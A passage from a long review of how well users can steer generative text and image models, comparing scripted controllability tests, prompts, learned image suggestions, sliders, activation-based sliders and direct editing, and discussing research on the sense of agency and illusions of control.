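For images, the team requested 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. FLUX-s did best, with correlations above 0.9 and a median error of 3.52 objects. Always drawing ten objects would give an average error of 5.2, so FLUX-s followed the request, though loosely. Position was harder to control. When the prompt specified a corner or the center, the generators tended to put the object in the center, and they used the top corners least. FLUX-s could place the object in all five positions but often put it in the wrong one.

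### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have published results from either method for the strongest models of late 2026. Several related tests cover newer or larger models, including commercial ones.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, for passages at five reading levels. The models came within about 12 percent of the requested length on average, but only 21 to 32 percent of the passages were in the right range of difficulty. The models exaggerated in both directions, which is severe miscalibration in the terms of the goal-space. Passages for the two easiest levels were about 2 to 3 grades too easy, and those for the two hardest were about 9 to 12 grades too hard.

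A feedback loop worked much better than single prompts. A program measured an existing passage, asked the model to replace words or restructure sentences, and kept an edit only if it brought the passage closer to the target and preserved enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. This put 92.5 to 98.8 percent of passages in the right range, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. Unlike the script in *GenCtrl*, the program could reject an edit that overshot the target and keep the earlier text. The comparison isn't exact, because the loop began with existing passages while the single prompts had to produce new ones.

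Zhou and colleagues are careful to treat their success rate as evidence of control over the program's formula, not over how hard a reader finds the text, because the program edits until the formula is satisfied. The content check can also miss changes in meaning. An edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass because the number would still be there.

Side effects also appear in tests that don't use readability formulas. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write at five levels of qualities such as humor and clarity, and had GPT-4.1 judge the order of the results. When Gemma 3 12B wrote stories with only clarity specified, the correlation between the requested and judged order was 0.92. It fell to 0.35 when the prompt also specified a level of politeness. Other pairs,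 such as formality and assertiveness, interfered much less. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering got worse as the goal became more specific.

Image generators still have difficulty producing the number of objects a user requests. In *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026), five commercial systems became much less accurate as the requested number rose, and all performed poorly above 50. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), Qwen-Image, a model with 20 billion parameters, produced the exact number in about 14 percent of 144 pictures, according to an automatic counter.

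But the counter was also unreliable. It matched human counts exactly on only 55 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures and missed an average of 2.5 objects per picture. *GenCtrl* used a different automatic detector for its counting test, so some of the 3.52-object error may have come from the detector rather than FLUX-s.

It is less clear whether position is still harder than number. In *SANEval* (2026), Google's Nano Banana scored 0.41 for position and 0.61 for number, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 0.44 and 0.60. However, the benchmark gives half a point for a wrong number as long as the object appears. If every object appeared, a score of 0.61 would mean that only about 22 percent of the numbers were right.

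### What a scripted user leaves out

Chang and colleagues measured four attributes at once but allowed only one request, so they could not see whether users would have corrected the side effects in a second or third turn. *GenCtrl* followed conversations for five turns but measured one attribute at a time, so it could miss a model doubling the length of the text while hitting the requested formality. Combining the two methods would require many conversations. Four attributes with ten bins each make 10,000 combinations. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0001, and the first bound would require about 161,000 conversations from every starting point.

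Both methods also depend on the script's wording. Few people would tell a chatbot that its answer scored 64.04 percent for formality when they wanted 76.19. They would more likely say that it sounds too casual or point to a particular sentence, and they might fix the text themselves, which neither test allows. A value outside the controllable set is therefore one that this script failed to reach reliably by prompting, though a more inventive user might reach it.

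The guarantees in *GenCtrl* are also specific to one combination of model, inputs, starting points and measuring program. *GenCtrl* states in its limitations section that they do not transfer to other combinations. In the formality test, the starting points were conversation openers written by another language model and unrelated to the task. A user who has spent twenty minutes on a legal letter and now wants a friendlier version has a quite different starting point.

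The choice of attributes matters at least as much. To check their formulas, Chang and colleagues had a small language model judge whether the original or the rewritten text was more formal or harder to read. Its judgments matched the formulas 73 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from the model's errors, but the formulas clearly don't capture everything readers mean by "formal" or "hard to read."

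A change counts as a side effect only if one of the scales measures it. If a model rewrote the choir volunteer's announcement and dropped the date of the concert, the announcement could still exactly match its target in the goal-space. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a broader definition of side effects, which includes damage to a model's fluency, general abilities and safety, but it probably wouldn't cover a missing date either.

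Scripted tests have an advantage over tests with people because they give every model the same requests, so differences between models can't come from differences in the users' skill. Side effects such as the link between difficulty and formality would be hard to find without a script, since few users would ask for the right combinations often enough.

Researchers could test how much the script matters by having people write the requests. They would show a participant a text, describe the desired change with a few examples instead of words like "slightly", and send the participant's own prompt to the model. If the error was about the same as with the template, the scripted test would be a reasonable substitute for this kind of task. If the error was much lower, the template would be causing some of it.

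## Prompts, sliders, suggestions and direct editing compared

The scripted tests steer a model only through typed requests, but users often have other ways to influence it. Suppose the choir volunteer finds the street in her poster too bright. She could describe the change by typing "make the street darker", set a position on a scale with a brightness slider, choose the darker of two versions, or edit the image directly by painting over the street lamps.

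To write a prompt, users have to know what they want and put it into words. Sliders remove the need for words, but only for attributes, such as brightness, that someone has already chosen to make adjustable. Choosing between two suggested images requires only a preference, though it gives the software little information about what the user wants. Direct editing leaves the least to the model's interpretation and usually takes the most skill.

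### Why describing is hard

In 1985 Donald Norman, Edwin Hutchins and James Hollan described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a user wants and knowing which actions will achieve it, and it is wide in a photo editor with forty unlabeled buttons. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and what the user understands of it. An editor that alters a picture without showing where has a wide gulf of evaluation.

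Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models expose a step designers used to take for granted, which is forming an intention. This is one of the seven stages into which Norman divided interaction, from setting a goal to judging the result. A word processor can leave that stage to the writer, because the Bold button works the same way whatever her reasons for clicking it. With a language model, the user has to express the intention in the prompt. "Write a toast for Taylor" is a clear request, but a good toast depends on details it omits, such as that Taylor is retiring, plays golf and would enjoy a joke.

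The paper calls the distance between a user's first intention and a prompt that will work the gulf of envisioning, and divides it into three gaps. The volunteer may not know what the model can do, such as whether it can render a date correctly (the capability gap). She may not know how to phrase her request (the instruction gap). She may not know what to expect back, so she cannot picture the result she is asking for (the intentionality gap). The theory draws on cognitive science, and the paper does not measure how wide the gaps are.

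Subramonyam and colleagues think that prompting narrows the gulf of execution, since users have no buttons to find. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, think a gulf remains, because people have to express degrees with vague phrases such as "more concise". One of their participants wanted a text cut to half its length and got a fifth. Users have the same difficulty under both views, which differ mostly on whether finding the right words counts as forming an intention or carrying it out.

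*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both models that understand users better and interfaces that make models easier to guide. Many of those interfaces apply an old principle of software design, recognition rather than recall. People usually find it easier to recognize what they want than to recall it, which is why menus are easier to learn than typed commands. Writing a prompt requires recall. The volunteer may never think of the word "overcast" but immediately recognize an overcast sky as what she wants when she sees one.

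### Choosing among suggested images

Vafa and colleagues compared choosing pictures with describing them in an experiment with 500 people, who tried to copy a picture as in the steerability benchmark. Everyone began with a typed prompt. With text steering, people rewrote the prompt after each picture. With image steering, the prompt stayed fixed, and people chose between the current picture and two variations offered by the program. Both methods allowed five attempts.

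The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model whose internal numbers they could change. It turns a list of numbers $z$, which combines the starting noise with a numerical form of the prompt, into a picture $f(z)$. A variation is

$x' = f(z + \varepsilon)$

where $\varepsilon$ is a list of random numbers. Their typical size matters. If they are too small, the two suggestions look almost alike, and if they are too large, the suggestions have little to do with the picture the user liked.

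One version of image steering drew $\varepsilon$ without any training. Another learned how large the changes should be in each round, depending on whether the user had just accepted or refused a suggestion. Learning this from real people would have required a great many of them, so the training used simulated users. Each had a goal image and a prompt that a real person had written for that image, and always picked the suggestion that DreamSim, the automatic similarity score, rated closest to the goal. After the last round, the program received a reward based on how similar the final image was to the goal, and reinforcement learning adjusted the size of the changes to increase that reward. The rule for making suggestions had no access to the goal itself, so it can serve real users whose goals are unknown.

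The goals were either pictures made from detailed captions or abstract tile patterns, which the researchers expected to be harder to describe. The table shows how often the final picture was closer to the goal than the first picture was, and the average gain in similarity.

| Steering mechanism | Caption pictures: final closer | Average gain | Tile patterns: final closer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
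| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 0.025 | 56% | 0.029 |
| Untrained suggestions | 62% | 0.040 | 67% | 0.053 |
| Learned suggestions | 74% | 0.053 | 71% | 0.072 |

For the caption pictures, learned suggestions beat prompts by about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They beat untrained suggestions by only about 1.7 standard errors, so it is less certain how much the training contributed. Rewriting prompts worked about as well for tiles as for the other pictures, although the tiles were supposed to be hard to describe.

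Some of the advantage may come from being able to keep a good picture, which has little to do with choosing. People steering by image could do this and lose only a turn, while people rewriting prompts got a new picture every time and were scored on their last one, even if an earlier one was better. A prompt-based product could also let users return to an earlier picture. The scoring may also favor the learned suggestions, since DreamSim was used both to train them and to score the results. No human raters checked the comparison.

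The model was also small and old. Photon-flash matched the 74 percent with text alone in the earlier benchmark, though human raters did the scoring there. Changing the model may therefore help as much as changing the steering mechanism.

A choice also conveys little information. Each round has three possible answers (either suggestion, or neither), so if the typed prompt uses one of the five attempts, the other four allow at most $3^4 = 81$ sequences of answers. A sentence can distinguish far more goals. Choosing is therefore better for adjusting a picture that a prompt has already brought close to the goal. Getting from a street to a snowy square by choosing would take a long time. Larger sets of suggestions would convey more, but the user would have to compare more pictures. Subramonyam and colleagues also warn that people fixate on the first examples they see and then explore fewer alternatives.

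### Ten sliders and a face

Before text prompts became common, researchers often steered image generators with sliders. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to match a target face using one to ten sliders that controlled StyleGAN2, a model that generates portraits. They made each target by moving every slider a random amount from a starting face, so an exact solution always existed, as in the later copying benchmark.

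The sliders had no labels. The researchers had used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to decide what each one changed. Everyone used two designs, a row of ordinary sliders and a version that showed five small faces along each slider to preview the effect of moving it. Moving any slider updated every preview.

More sliders made the task significantly harder and led people to take more actions. With five positions per slider, ten sliders have nearly ten million combinations. A slider based on a direction found by statistics may change both hair and skin tone, so fixing the hair can spoil the skin tone, and the user has to go back. If each slider changed one separate feature, the number of combinations would hardly matter, because the user could set the sliders one after another.

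Previews helped people move more directly toward the target, and participants liked them. Dang and colleagues found no evidence that previews made anyone faster or more accurate, perhaps because looking at fifty faces takes time. The previews also didn't always make clear what a slider did. The study shows that adding controls can make a model harder to steer, but it had no condition with text prompts, so it can't show whether sliders are better than prompts.

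### What a slider moves

*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* compares how 51 systems connect a visible control to the model. In GANSlider, the mapping from one to the other is

$w_1 = w_0 + s\,\Delta w$

where $w_0$ describes the current face, $s$ is the slider's position and $\Delta w$ is a fixed direction. SliderSpace, a later system, has the same formula, but $w$ stands for the model's weights. Prompt-to-Prompt has no slider at all. When the user edits a word, the software reuses part of the attention pattern from the original picture, which links words to regions, and so preserves much of the layout.

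Most of the 51 systems have a fixed connection between each control and one operation inside the model. This is simple to build but doesn't even out a slider's effect. Suppose that moving a slider to position $s$, between 0 and 1, produces a share $s^2$ of the total visible change. The first half of the slider then produces a quarter of the change, and a user who stops halfway expecting a medium effect gets a weak one. A designer who knew this could make the visible change proportional to the movement by sending the model $\sqrt{u}$ whenever the user chose position $u$. The review proposes learning such corrections from automatic measures of how different two pictures look.

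### Sliders from the user's own words

Zhang and colleagues tried to combine the range of a prompt with the precision of a slider. In their technique, Malleable Prompting, the user types a request such as "write a friendly blog post in three paragraphs". The software turns "friendly" into a slider and "three paragraphs" into a counter, and the user can select any other phrase and attach a control to it.

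The slider works on the probabilities of the next word. Let $p_0$ be a word's probability when the prompt lacks "friendly", and $p_1$ its probability when the prompt includes it. The software uses

$\log p_\lambda = \log p_0 + \lambda\,(\log p_1 - \log p_0)$

where $\lambda$ is the slider's setting, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. At 0 the word "friendly" has no effect, and at 1 it has its ordinary effect. Suppose "friendly" raises the probability of "folks" from 0.01 to 0.03. It has tripled the probability once, so at a setting of 2 it triples it twice, to 0.09, and at 3 it reaches 0.27. (The software then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.)

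This method was better calibrated than writing a number into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues raised the requested intensity of qualities such as formality one step at a time on a seven-point scale, and had a language model judge the results. Judged intensity rose by 0.61 per step with their method and by 0.32 with instructions such as "formality: 2/7", where 1 would be perfect calibration. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters. The test also covered a much wider range of $\lambda$ than the finished slider offers, so the slider's calibration could differ.

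A study of 12 people then compared the technique with an ordinary chat window. Participants had 15 minutes to reproduce a target text and then two variants of it, each defined by four preferences such as audience and tone. Texts written with the widgets met an average of 3.61 of the four preferences (90 percent), compared with 3.31 (83 percent) for texts written by chat (p = .036). The gain was modest, and the score for chat was already high.

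Factors other than the sliders may explain the gain. Both conditions used the same 8-billion-parameter model to write the text, but the widget version also used GPT-5.3, a much stronger model, to analyze prompts and suggest preferences. Unlike the chat window, the widget version also highlighted the words each widget had influenced and kept a map of earlier drafts. The targets varied along dimensions from the researchers' list of preferences, which had also guided the design of the widgets.

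Sliders made up about half of the 530 widgets participants created but 86 percent of the 769 adjustments. Participants used sliders mostly for tone, and on-off switches to choose whether to include something. Eight of the 12 participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. One participant understood a slider's middle positions only after pushing it to its maximum to see what "professional" meant there. This is another example of the gulf of envisioning, even though the user no longer has to phrase anything.

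### Sliders from the model's own variation

A slider made from a prompt still depends on recall, because the user has to mention a quality such as friendliness or accept a suggestion of it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead derives sliders from the model's behavior. It has the model write 30 versions of the requested text and records the activations (the numbers passed between the model's layers) for each version. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and up to three become sliders. Another language model reads texts from both ends of each direction and names the direction, for example "Formality".

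When the user moves the sliders, the software changes the activations $h$ at one layer of the model to

$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \sum_k \alpha_k \hat v_k$

where $\hat v_k$ is the direction of slider $k$, with a length of 1, and $\alpha_k$ is its position, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by the length of $h$ keeps the push in proportion to the activations.

Sixteen people revised the same five short texts once with these sliders and once by prompting the same model. In the slider condition, they were told to rely on the sliders, although the full program also accepts typed instructions. The ratings are on seven-point scales.

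| Median | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Self-rated success | 6 | 6 |

People made more revisions with the sliders, but each took only about 0.7 minutes, compared with 1.6 for a prompt. They probably saved time by not having to write a request, since the model took an average of 15 seconds to respond to a slider.

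Equal success ratings don't clearly show that users reached the same goals, because there was no target text and no outsider judged the results. Someone with three sliders may be satisfied sooner because she can see how little else she can change. The ratings could mean that people got what they wanted with less work, or that they lowered their goals.

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 said they would not have thought to request them in a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but "couldn't think of how to describe it", and found a slider called "Dissonance". Another wanted "more seriousness" in a work message and recognized "Formality" as what they had meant.

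In both examples, the person already had a goal and the slider supplied a word for it. A slider could also create the goal. A writer who sees one labeled "Vividness" may decide that her paragraph needs to be more vivid, though she was content with it a minute earlier. Psychologists who study preferences have long argued that people often form them by looking at the options. The questionnaire can't distinguish the two cases, but participants wrote down their intended change before they saw the sliders, so counting how many later adjustments served that intention would help.

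A chatbot might also suggest useful sliders without any analysis of activations. Eight more people compared the names of the discovered sliders with names proposed by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model. They judged 81 percent of the discovered sliders' names useful, compared with 84 percent of the chatbot's. They found 29 percent of the discovered sliders' names both useful and unexpected, compared with 17 percent of the chatbot's. They judged only the names, without moving any sliders.

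Eight participants said they would use prompts for their own writing, and eight said sliders. Those who preferred prompts wanted to explain exactly what they had in mind, and several people wanted both. Five of the 16 had added a slider of their own. Sliders evidently have side effects too, since participants were lukewarm about whether they changed only what their labels described (a median of 4.5), and 13 used a display that marked the differences between drafts.

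### Whether a label keeps its meaning

Whether a slider does what its label suggests may depend on the model and the object. Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* with six models of a kind that design tools use to judge how well a shape fits a word. They had each model rank up to 500 objects of each of ten types, such as chairs, jars and cars. All the objects were plain gray, so only shape could affect the rankings. To rank them from cheap to luxurious, they subtracted the model's numerical representation of "cheap" from that of "luxurious" and measured how far each object lay in the resulting direction.

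They then compared the models' rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means two models put the objects in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The average was 0.44 for geometric pairs such as tall and short, 0.36 for impressions such as modern and traditional, and 0.14 for pairs that have nothing to do with shape, such as loud and quiet.

Agreement varied widely around the averages. For "luxurious" against "cheap", it was 0.47 for jars but only 0.10 for bookshelves, below the level for irrelevant words. A company that replaced the model behind a "luxurious" slider might notice little change in its jars but a large change in its bookshelves. Bux and colleagues propose that designers offer a control for a type of object when agreement is clearly above the level for irrelevant words, mark it as provisional when the margin of error overlaps that level, and otherwise withhold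 it.

The rule is easy to apply because it needs no human ratings, but the lack of ratings is also its weakness. The models may agree with each other because they learned from similar data, yet disagree with people about what looks luxurious. They also ranked existing objects, while a slider has to produce new ones. The test can therefore identify labels that are probably unreliable, but it can't confirm that a label is right.

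The meaning of a label can also change within a single model. DimSteer offered a slider called "Formality" both for a message celebrating a product launch and for an urgent request to fix a crash. It found the direction separately for each prompt, so the same label refers to two different changes. A writer who has learned what the slider does to one message can't be sure it will do the same to the next.

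### Editing by hand

Some changes are easier to make by hand than to describe in words. Liebers, Pfützenreuter and colleagues (2024), in *Computer, Generate!*, studied this in virtual reality, where users could speak a request and then move, resize and color the resulting objects by hand. In a preliminary test with 18 people, voice commands were significantly less accurate than a handheld controller for moving and turning objects. Voice worked well for creating an object, because naming it is usually enough.

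In the main experiment, 27 people used three methods to build a garden with five objects to match a template. In the all-at-once method, they described the whole garden in a single spoken command and then corrected the result by hand. In the step-by-step method, they requested one object and adjusted it before requesting the next. In the intermediate method, they requested all the objects together but could pause to adjust each one as it appeared.

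The all-at-once method needed about half as many manual adjustments as the step-by-step method (a median of 13 versus 24). The researchers had expected this to make it easier to use and more satisfying. They found no significant difference in usability, time or the correctness of the garden, but with 27 people a simple test would often miss differences smaller than about 0.55 standard deviations. Participants felt more in control when they worked step by step.

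Their explanation fits the gulf of envisioning. To describe everything at once, they had to imagine the finished garden and put every object, color and position into one long sentence. When they worked step by step, they could look at the garden before deciding what to do next. The speech recognition also made mistakes and stopped recording after 20 seconds. Better recognition might make long commands easier, but users would still have to specify where the bench should go.

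These participants all edited the output, whereas *Noise Pilot* (Smith, Almeda and colleagues, 2026) lets artists edit the process that makes it. It displays the diffusion loop, in which the model repeatedly estimates the noise in an image and removes some of it, as a diagram of connected boxes that the user can add, remove or rewire. For example, an artist can have the model estimate the noise for one prompt, turn the image upside down and estimate the noise for another prompt, then turn the second estimate back and blend the two. Repeating this at every step produces a picture that looks like people around a campfire one way up and an old man the other. Smith and colleagues say such results are impossible with prompting alone.

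Nine artists with technical experience used the program for about ten hours each over two weeks. They made 3,183 changes to prompts and settings, 3,794 to the steps before and after the diffusion loop, and 2,364 inside the loop. Seven of the nine changed the loop. These counts don't measure which controls the artists preferred, because rewiring a diagram takes many small changes, while rewriting a prompt may take only one.

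One artist blended a photograph of a building into each step and got a series of soft, dreamlike pictures in a consistent style. Another added a box that shifted the image a little at every step, and saw that sailboats appeared to move across the water as the picture formed. The same artist tried and failed to put a different image in each of the red, green and blue channels, and could not tell whether it was possible. A third said that "Prompting alone is still king" and found the new features an effort to use.

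Access to the process therefore widened the range of what these artists could make, which narrows the producibility gap. There is no evidence that it helped them reach a goal chosen in advance, and the failed color experiment suggests that it could make this harder. The study had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy or effort. Its participants also worked differently from people copying a target, and artists who welcome accidents may have no use for a slider that works exactly as labeled.

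### The mechanisms side by side

No experiment described here compares all four kinds of input using the same people, model and goal. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Participants could copy pictures from a current image generator using prompts, sliders, suggestions or a brush, and a fifth group could combine them freely. Everyone should be able to return to an earlier picture, and people should judge the results. The experimenters should record time as well as the number of attempts, since one prompt can take longer than several slider movements.

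Until then, the figures below come from different tasks and models, and readers should compare each with its own baseline only.

| Mechanism | What the user supplies | Measured effect on reaching a goal | Measured effect on effort | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a prompt | A description | Final picture closer than the first in 55% of cases | Median effort of 6 out of 7 when revising texts | Serves as the baseline in several studies |
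| Learned image suggestions | A prompt, then choices | Final picture closer in 74% of cases | Not measured | Moderate: 500 people, but one old model and automatic scoring |
| Unlabeled sliders | Positions on up to ten scales | More sliders made matching harder; previews gave no detectable gain in accuracy | More sliders meant more actions; previews saved no detectable time | Good on the number of sliders (138 people); none on sliders against prompts |
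| Widgets made from a prompt | A description, then positions and choices | 3.61 of 4 preferences met, against 3.31 by chat | Not measured | Weak: 12 people, and extra help from a stronger model |
| Sliders found in the model's variation | Positions on one to three scales | Self-rated success about the same as with prompts | Median effort of 2, against 6; 3.2 minutes per task, against 5.7 | Moderate on effort (16 people); weak on reaching a goal |
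| Spoken request with manual edits | A description and edits | No significant difference between working all at once and step by step | 13 manual adjustments all at once, 24 step by step; no significant difference in time | Moderate: 27 people, one kind of scene |
| Editing the diffusion process | Changes to the procedure | Not measured, though some results were out of reach of prompts | Not measured; some artists found it difficult | Weak: nine artists, no comparison group |

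## Feeling in control and being in control

Much of the evidence on interaction designs comes from users' own ratings. People who revised texts with DimSteer's sliders, for example, rated their success as highly as when they typed prompts, but nobody else judged the texts. Ratings like these are good evidence of control only if people can tell how much control they have.

Psychologists studied that question long before generative models existed, in experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own action.

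### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a numbered scale. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) points out that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them.

Intentional binding avoids the question. When people deliberately cause something, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. In the original method, participants watch a clock hand that takes 2.56 seconds to go around. In separate blocks they press a key that does nothing, hear a tone they did not cause, or press a key that produces a tone a quarter of a second later. They then report where the hand was when one of these events happened. Binding is

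$B = (a_1 - a_0) + (e_0 - e_1)$

where $a$ is the reported time of the keypress and $e$ the reported time of the tone, both measured from the true time. The subscript is 1 when the key caused the tone and 0 when the event happened alone. If the keypress seems 15 milliseconds later than it does alone, and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, binding is 60 milliseconds. Many newer experiments just ask people to estimate the interval. This is quicker but lacks the baseline, so only the differences between conditions are informative.

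Binding disappears when the action is involuntary, which is the main reason for treating it as a sign of agency. But Wen and colleagues also caution that the measure is noisy, needs many trials, and agrees with people's ratings in only some experiments. They add that it may reflect how seeing one event as the cause of another affects the perception of time, and a person can see such a connection without feeling that she was the cause.

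*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes a case in which binding was completely at odds with participants' beliefs about who had caused a tone. Participants shared a task with a hidden partner, and either of them could cause the tone. With a human partner, binding occurred even when participants knew the partner had caused the tone. With a computer partner, it did not occur even when participants knew they had caused it themselves.

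### Four levels of autopilot

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory steer a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also entered it. At the highest level the participant only watched. A message reported the result 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later, and the participant estimated the delay.

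The estimates grew longer with each level of automation, which means that binding weakened. Participants' ratings of how strongly they had caused the maneuver also fell with each level. The button press was the same at the three lower levels, so both measures must have depended on what people had done before they pressed it, such as choosing the heading. At the shortest delay, however, the level of automation had no significant effect on the estimates.

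The researchers also correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings across the four levels. The correlation averaged −0.84, which the researchers cite in support of binding as a measure of agency. But any two measures that change steadily over four levels will be strongly correlated, whether or not they measure the same thing.

In another experiment that Limerick and colleagues describe, David Coyle and others had a computer help people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding weakened significantly with medium and strong help, but not with mild help, even though the computer was doing what people intended. This suggests a threshold beyond which help reduces people's sense of agency. The threshold may depend on the outcome. In a similar task with a joystick, binding weakened with automation when people missed the target, but this pattern did not appear when they hit it.

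### The least reliable assistant

Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, tested how an assistant's accuracy affects binding. Their analysis covered 34 people, who had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and press a key to avoid it. Participants chose the direction themselves on some trials and had to follow an assistant's choice on others. The assistant came in three versions: less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, and more accurate.

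Participants underestimated the delay between their keypress and a sound by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable assistant and by 127 milliseconds with the most reliable one. If this underestimation, called binding, measures felt control, people felt most in control with the least reliable assistant. However, their average satisfaction was 39 with that assistant and 74 with the most reliable one. The difference in binding appeared only when the assistant displayed its confidence in each choice.

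The researchers suggest that people put more effort into a task when they can't rely on their assistant. That is plausible, but it implies that binding measures effort at least as much as felt control. Another result also casts doubt on the measure. When the assistant did not display its confidence, binding was stronger when it imposed a choice than when participants chose freely, the reverse of what a measure of agency should show. The researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt, so the experiment can't settle whether binding tracks that feeling.

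Binding is also unsuitable for most generative tools, because it works best when the effect follows the action within about a second. It might work for autocomplete or a slider with an instant preview. For a chatbot or an image generator that takes ten seconds to respond, researchers have to rely on questionnaires.

### When the result matches the intention

Assistance can also increase felt control while it reduces actual control. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite a pointing game in which players felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. They also cite a later experiment in which assistance increased felt control up to a point. Once automation passed 90 percent, performance kept improving, but people felt less in control and could no longer credit themselves with the success.

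Wen and colleagues consider reaching the goal especially important to the sense of agency. People can feel strongly in control if they achieve what they intended, even when the movements leading to it are unexpected.

A recent study of generative design had a similar result. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (Bhat, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 14 people redesigned the screens of their health apps with Figma Make, which turns prompts into working interfaces. Their agreement with "I felt genuinely in control of the design" averaged 4.29 out of 5, with so little variation that everyone must have answered 4 or 5.

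Yet the tool had made many of the decisions. It gave one participant a way to track the phases of the menstrual cycle, which she "wouldn't have actually thought of" and was glad to keep. Another asked for activity goals that would adjust to events in the user's life, and the tool added a multiplier for the goal. This participant wanted the tool to ask how the goal should change before making so many changes at once. Neither participant had requested the addition, and the main difference was whether they agreed with it. Bhat and colleagues conclude that how much control people felt depended less on whether the AI made decisions than on whether those decisions fitted what people intended.

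Participants also gave high ratings despite clear limits on what they could get. Three participants designed chatbots, and all three designs had the same layout of message bubbles, suggested questions and a text box. One of them had supplied a picture of something different and asked the tool to turn the navigation bar into the text field, but it changed only the bar's label.

These findings suggest why users' sense of control can differ from their actual control. A user feels in control when the result matches her intention, but she can't tell from a single success whether the output would have changed if her goal had been different.

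Researchers could measure how far feeling in control misleads people by adding a step to an ordinary user study. After participants finish the task and rate their control, researchers would give them a different goal and have judges rate how closely their new output fits it. If the participants who felt most in control did no better than the rest, felt control would be a poor guide to actual control for that design.

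### Settings that do nothing

Some social media sites let people adjust their feeds with settings whose effects are hard to check. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, even if the controls had a random effect. People often blamed themselves when the results were not what they expected. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues reported that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

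Hsu's team, which included Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 American adults. Each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, while others had a slider that looked the same but showed a random seventh of the posts at each position. A third group had a button that only swapped the first two threads, and the rest had no setting.

The effect nearly vanished in the new study. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between people with the working slider and people with no setting and a shuffled feed. A further analysis of 123 Twitter users also found only small effects. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the original slider had a real benefit because the earlier study displayed ten posts at a time, so even a random slider gave people more to read. People in the new study could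 scroll for more posts.

Fewer than a third of the people with a fake slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent, and the working slider did no better. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose whether to use the slider, although the researchers adjusted for some likely differences between users and non-users.

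The follow-up also exposed a problem with asking people about control. Twitter users who had a slider but didn't use it reported more control than people without one, yet they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these users meant they could have changed the feed, while people who used the slider meant they had changed it. A questionnaire item such as "I felt in control" does not distinguish between these two meanings.

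*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to doubt that people are easily fooled. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice, for example between equally good lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they preferred unless it actually made that result more likely. Expecting a good result is not quite the same as feeling that one caused it, but a fake control probably has to offer more than a choice to convince people. The random slider was labeled as having an effect, and the feed visibly changed when people moved it.

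### Signing a machine's postcard

People can also claim to have made something without feeling that they did. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Fiona Draxler and colleagues had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For another, they could change up to 30 words of a text by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. For the other two, they chose one of three finished texts in one case and were given a text without a choice in the other.

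Participants leaned toward saying the text should belong to the AI for all three kinds of machine-written postcard, with no significant difference between the kinds. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most of the others signed with their own names. Seventeen thought nobody should have to disclose the use of AI, and some compared AI to a tool or a human ghostwriter.

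The ratings of control followed a different pattern. People felt more in control when they could edit the text than when they could not, but they felt no more in control when choosing among three texts than when receiving one. The three postcards were about the same sights and may not have differed in any way the participants cared about. With only 30 participants, the study could also have missed a small difference. The result still matters for products that offer a few alternatives and describe this as putting the user in charge.

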